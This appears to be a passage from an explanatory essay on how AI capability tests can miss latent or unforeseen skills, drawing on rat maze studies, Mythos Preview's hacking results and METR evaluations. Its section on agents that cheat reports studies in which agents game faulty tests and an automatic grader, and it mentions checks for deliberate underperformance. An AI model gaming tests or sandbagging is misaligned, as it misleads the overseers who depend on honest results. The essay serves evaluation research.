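This doubt hardly applies to agents trained from scratch, such as the hiders and seekers, which had no earlier training on text about ramps or forts. They learned all their skills in the game, apart from what the designers built into their bodies and surroundings.

In principle, an agent acting at random could also pass the test, since any sequence of actions will eventually occur. But if a strategy needs 50 correct actions in a row, with six options at each step, the chance of success is about 1 in 10³⁹. If that counted as a hidden ability, the term would be meaningless. The test is informative only when k is small enough for success to reflect something the model has learned.

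Yue and colleagues suggest why language models rarely start this way. A model producing words at random would almost never earn a reward, because there are so many possible sentences. Pretraining makes success common enough to learn from, but it also keeps the model close to what it has read. A kitten is closer to the language model, because it starts with inherited movements that play might refine or merely bring out.

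### Why the distinction matters less in practice

Training can greatly change what an agent can do by making a skill it already has more reliable. Suppose a task has ten steps, and each requires the same skill. An agent with a 1% chance of success at each step will almost never finish the task. If training raises that chance to 90%, the agent will finish about 35% of the time.

Wu and colleagues found that training raised a model's success on the first try from 12% to 96% on a difficult task that involved colouring a network so that linked points differ. With 2,048 tries, the trained and untrained models both solved every problem. By the pass@k test, training added nothing, but only the trained model would be useful to someone who needed an answer straight away.

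Repeated tries can sometimes make up for unreliability. A model with a 1% chance of success per try needs about 230 tries to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, which may be practical if a computer can recognise the right answer. Repeated tries don't help an agent that cannot tell which try worked, or whose failed tries have consequences, such as sending the wrong payment. The origin of a skill matters more to someone trying to predict the results of training, because repeated sampling before training can reveal a rare ability but not one the model has yet to learn.

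## Whether capability tests would reveal a skill learned in play

Giving a model many tries can uncover an ability it rarely shows, but only if testers choose a task that calls for the ability and the model makes an effort. Long before anyone tested AI, psychologists found that a rat can know its way through a maze and show little sign of it.

### Rats that had already learned the maze

In 1930 Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik reported an experiment in which hungry rats each ran through a maze once a day. According to *Psych in Real Life*, a teaching text, some rats found food at the end every time, others never did, and the rest found none until day 11.

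On day 12 and afterwards, these late-fed rats did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to a textbook chart from Macmillan. According to another Macmillan textbook, they ran even faster. By day 12 the late-fed rats had had only one rewarded run, compared with eleven for the rats fed from the start. They could hardly have learned the whole route from one meal, so they must have learned most of it while wandering without a reward. Tolman called this latent learning. Psychologists concluded that an animal can learn more than its behaviour shows, and *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, a teaching chart that follows all three groups for 22 days, is named after that conclusion.

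A tester who stopped on day 10 would have concluded that the unfed rats had learned little. The maze was a good enough test of whether a rat knew the route, but these rats had no reason to hurry. Negative results in research on play may also reflect a lack of motivation rather than a lack of skill. That is less likely for Caro's cats and the juggling otters, because prey and meat gave those animals a reason to try.

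Tolman and Honzik's rats were hungry, so by Burghardt's criteria they were exploring rather than playing. The experimenters also had an easier job than someone testing an AI agent, because they knew that the rats might have learned the route and that food would probably get them to use it.

### How a test can miss a skill

A test of an AI agent can miss a skill because none of the tasks requires it, because the agent doesn't use it on a task that does, or because the skill depends on notes, tools or other agents that the testers left out.

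A skill that nobody foresaw is especially likely to have no test that requires it. Cloos and colleagues did not know that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, so if they had written all their tests before the first run, they would have had no reason to include one that required such a throw. Observing agents instead of testing them has a similar problem. Cloos and colleagues had a language model sort the agents' activities into a fixed list of types, and they acknowledge that this list limits how much variety their count can detect.

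Even with a suitable task, testers still have to draw the skill out. Clear instructions, the right tools and enough tries may bring out a model's skill, as food brought out the rats'. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its model to look for security flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being secure. In about a thousand runs, the model once found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a computer remotely. If only one run in a thousand finds such a flaw, a test with ten runs has about a 1% chance of finding it, and a test with a thousand runs would still miss it more than a third of the time. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the whole search cost nearly $20,000.

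Testers also have to consider whether a model is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged it unlikely that GPT-5 was doing so, partly because of an AI review of the model's reasoning.

The simplest thing a test can leave out is a model's notes. One agent on the island wrote itself a ten-step route up the Spire, with coordinates and the direction to approach from. A test that gives the same model an empty folder will miss what that agent learned. A model might take all its tests without notes and then accumulate them over months of work for a customer.

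### Agents that cheat in company

Other agents can make an even bigger difference than notes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that came with a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to get past it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Some agents worked alone, while others could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether each submission had been accepted. The shares below come from separate experiments:

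| What the agent had in front of it | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| An empty record, and a sentence stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Someone who tested these agents one at a time would have measured 7% and had little warning of the 94%. Vaid recommends that testers let agents see other agents' graded work. That is sensible, but the table shows that agents can also cheat readily without teammates. With the sentence about acceptance, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Changing one line of an ordinary single-agent test would have exposed much of the problem, but testers would have needed to know which line to change.

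This partly reflects willingness rather than skill, since some lone agents already knew how to cheat. A teammate's code may also have supplied a method. When lone agents saw a working cheat with no name attached, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 otherwise. The effect also varied by model. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

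Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty). When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% compared with 32%). The island agents' notes passed on techniques very well, so notes may preserve methods better than habits.

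A test that includes teammates could still miss the behaviour. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On one problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

In a group, one agent can also discover a trick that the others then use. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes an account of a Google DeepMind experiment in which a group of agents worked on 71 problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to exploit the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get credit for the other 34 problems. About 14% of the agents were willing to use the trick, while 24% refused and took steps such as reporting the cheats. Testing the agents separately might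 have caught the one that discovered the trick, but probably not those that learned it from the library.

### How developers look for skills they did not train

Developers and outside testers mostly check for abilities they already have reason to expect or fear. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its testing, covers standard benchmarks, cybersecurity, and whether the model behaves as its developer intends, and it includes a largely qualitative section. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023. It began with questions in a chat window, moved on to contests in which the model must break into a system to find hidden text, and now simulates attacks on whole networks.

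METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, assessed a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, mainly from information that Anthropic supplied. That information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026). METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research project.

Each of the 212 benchmarks measures something that somebody thought of in advance, so the tests are better at showing how far a known ability has grown than at finding one that nobody has imagined. Testers may still notice something odd during an interview or an open-ended project.

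### Security skills without security training

Claude Mythos Preview shows how strong an untrained skill can be. Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to find and exploit security flaws. They attribute these abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic also runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

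By this account, training didn't reward the skill, although the word "explicitly" leaves open that it did so indirectly. A model that learns to find and fix faults in programs practises much of what an attacker needs, and Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements help with both fixing and exploiting faults. Anthropic was already testing successive models for the skill, and AISI had watched this kind of ability improve for years, so it wasn't wholly unforeseen. The surprise was mostly how strong the skill was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploiting flaws, and put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

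Anthropic's explanation doesn't involve play, so play is not the only source of unintended skills. This also makes it harder to show that play produced a particular skill. A model that shows an unexpected ability after months of self-play might have gained the same ability from any training that made it generally more capable.

Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Among 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so part of the rise may reflect more searching. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already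 scanned.

If earlier models could have found many of the same flaws, then some of this ability was latent, and nobody had spent enough on searching to reveal it. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's claim doesn't settle whether earlier models could have done this. Still, a sudden rise in what models achieve can come from more searching as well as from a new skill.

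### When models outgrow the tests

A test also stops being informative when models complete nearly all of its tasks. Epoch AI cites this as one reason some people thought Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them, and the gap became clear only on newer, harder ones.

METR has the same difficulty measuring a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had guessed how long a person would take.

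By June, METR could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit. It judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, based partly on additional evidence from Anthropic. Comparing a model with the trend is a reasonable way to estimate general progress but a poor way to detect an unexpected skill. A few months earlier, the trend would have been off by about 7 months for Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws.

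METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Long tasks also take a lot of skilled work to prepare. For example, timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

Many abilities involve tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original set. Tests can therefore overstate some abilities and miss others.

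### Asking models to write the tests

Having one model propose tests for another could make the search for unintended skills much broader than a team of people could manage by hand. The model can quickly write thousands of tasks, try them out, and concentrate on areas where the results are unexpected.

So far, models have not been good at designing tests. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models are improving, though, and METR places recent ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Even a model that writes good tests may share its designers' blind spots, because it has learned from much the same human writing as they did. It would also tend to propose tasks that are easy to grade, and an odd new skill may not produce a result that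 a grader recognises as success.

Another method is to let agents play and then read their notes. Seven of the thirteen island agents recorded the technique of jumping before a throw, although no one had asked them to look for it. A designer who read those notes would learn that the technique existed and could then write a test for it. But this method finds only what the agents happen to try, and the other six never recorded the technique in thirty hours. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, like the hiders and seekers, leave no notes in English, so people would have to watch their games.

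### Fine-tuning as a probe

After its hide-and-seek experiment, OpenAI proposed measuring agents' progress by how well they do on new tasks after a little further training, as it had done with the hiders and seekers. The usual measures work badly in competitive games. An agent's reward may stay the same while both sides improve. A rating based on matches against earlier versions shows that an agent is getting better, but not whether it has learned a new skill or improved an old one. Statistics on movement are also ambiguous, because the total distance doesn't show which direction the agents moved.

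It is hard to know how much extra training to give. A short period did not bring out the hiders' skill at placing boxes, so a tester who relied on the probe would have underestimated them. But with enough extra training, any agent might learn to build a shelter, and its final score would not show what it knew at the start. Testers therefore need the comparison with untrained agents, which works best when they record how performance changes throughout the extra training. The method still needs foresight, because someone has to choose the tasks.

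### Testing throughout training

Testing copies of an agent from several points in its training can show when a skill appears and catch skills that later disappear. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, were best at counting objects before they had learned to use boxes or ramps, so a test at the end would have understated how well they could once count.

An early result can be badly out of date by the time training ends. Some of the published tests of Mythos Preview used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability. According to Epoch AI, the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Improvement can also be sudden, as it was on the factory puzzles Sun and colleagues used. Developers who test at intervals could easily miss such a jump until the next round, so they need to test the final version whatever the earlier results were.

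Tests that give credit for partial success should provide more warning. A test that counted only complete control of a program would have given Opus 4.6 a score of zero, whereas Anthropic's five-level scale recorded well over a hundred basic crashes and one at level 3. The next model took complete control of ten programs, and that one level 3 crash was not a clear sign that this would happen.

Partial scores are also less helpful when the new skill combines several others. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join these into a complete one. A model could do well on each part for some time before it could put the parts together, and separate tests of the parts would not show when it gained that ability.

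### Testing agents with their memories

If a skill depends on an agent's notes, testers can provide them. They should also test the agent without its notes, because experience sometimes makes an agent worse. One island agent never got onto a raised platform because it held a false belief about jumping, and testing only that agent would have suggested that the model could not climb at all.

Cloos and colleagues' thirteen agents started out the same but recorded different techniques and mistakes, so no one agent's notes could represent the rest. Running each of 212 benchmarks with and without notes, tools and other agents, in every combination, would take 1,696 tests, even with only one set of notes, one set of tools and one team. Testers would have to concentrate on the setups that customers are likely to use. They could also keep testing after release, when agents have built up memories that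 the developer has not seen.

### Whether there has been much to miss

A sceptic might say that these tests would find little, because most of the unforeseen skills that agents have learned in games have been weak or useless elsewhere. Box surfing depends on a flaw in the simulated physics, and the hiders' fort-building did not help them build a shelter elsewhere. The mid-jump throw is useful mainly on an island with a tall column to aim at. Language models trained on games have improved outside them, but mainly at mathematics and reasoning, which researchers were already testing. On this view, testers should worry more about general training, which gave Mythos Preview far more dangerous abilities than any game has given an agent.

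The evidence so far favours the sceptic, but part of it is biased. Researchers can report only the skills they noticed, and a skill that is useful in some unexpected setting is harder to notice than one that wins the game. The sceptic can fairly reply that nobody should count undetected skills as evidence. The hiders and seekers also knew only what they had learned in their arena. An agent built on a language model can describe an odd discovery in words and apply it to a problem that looks quite different, so its discoveries might transfer more widely.

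An experiment could help estimate how often capability tests miss skills learned in play. One team would hide several useful features in a simulated world, as the island's designers did with the rock that produces blocks, and leave agents to play there. A second team, unaware of these features, would write the capability tests. The agents' logs would show which features they had learned to use, and the test results would show how many of those skills the second team had missed. Putting some of the same features into a new world would then show whether the missed skills were useful elsewhere.
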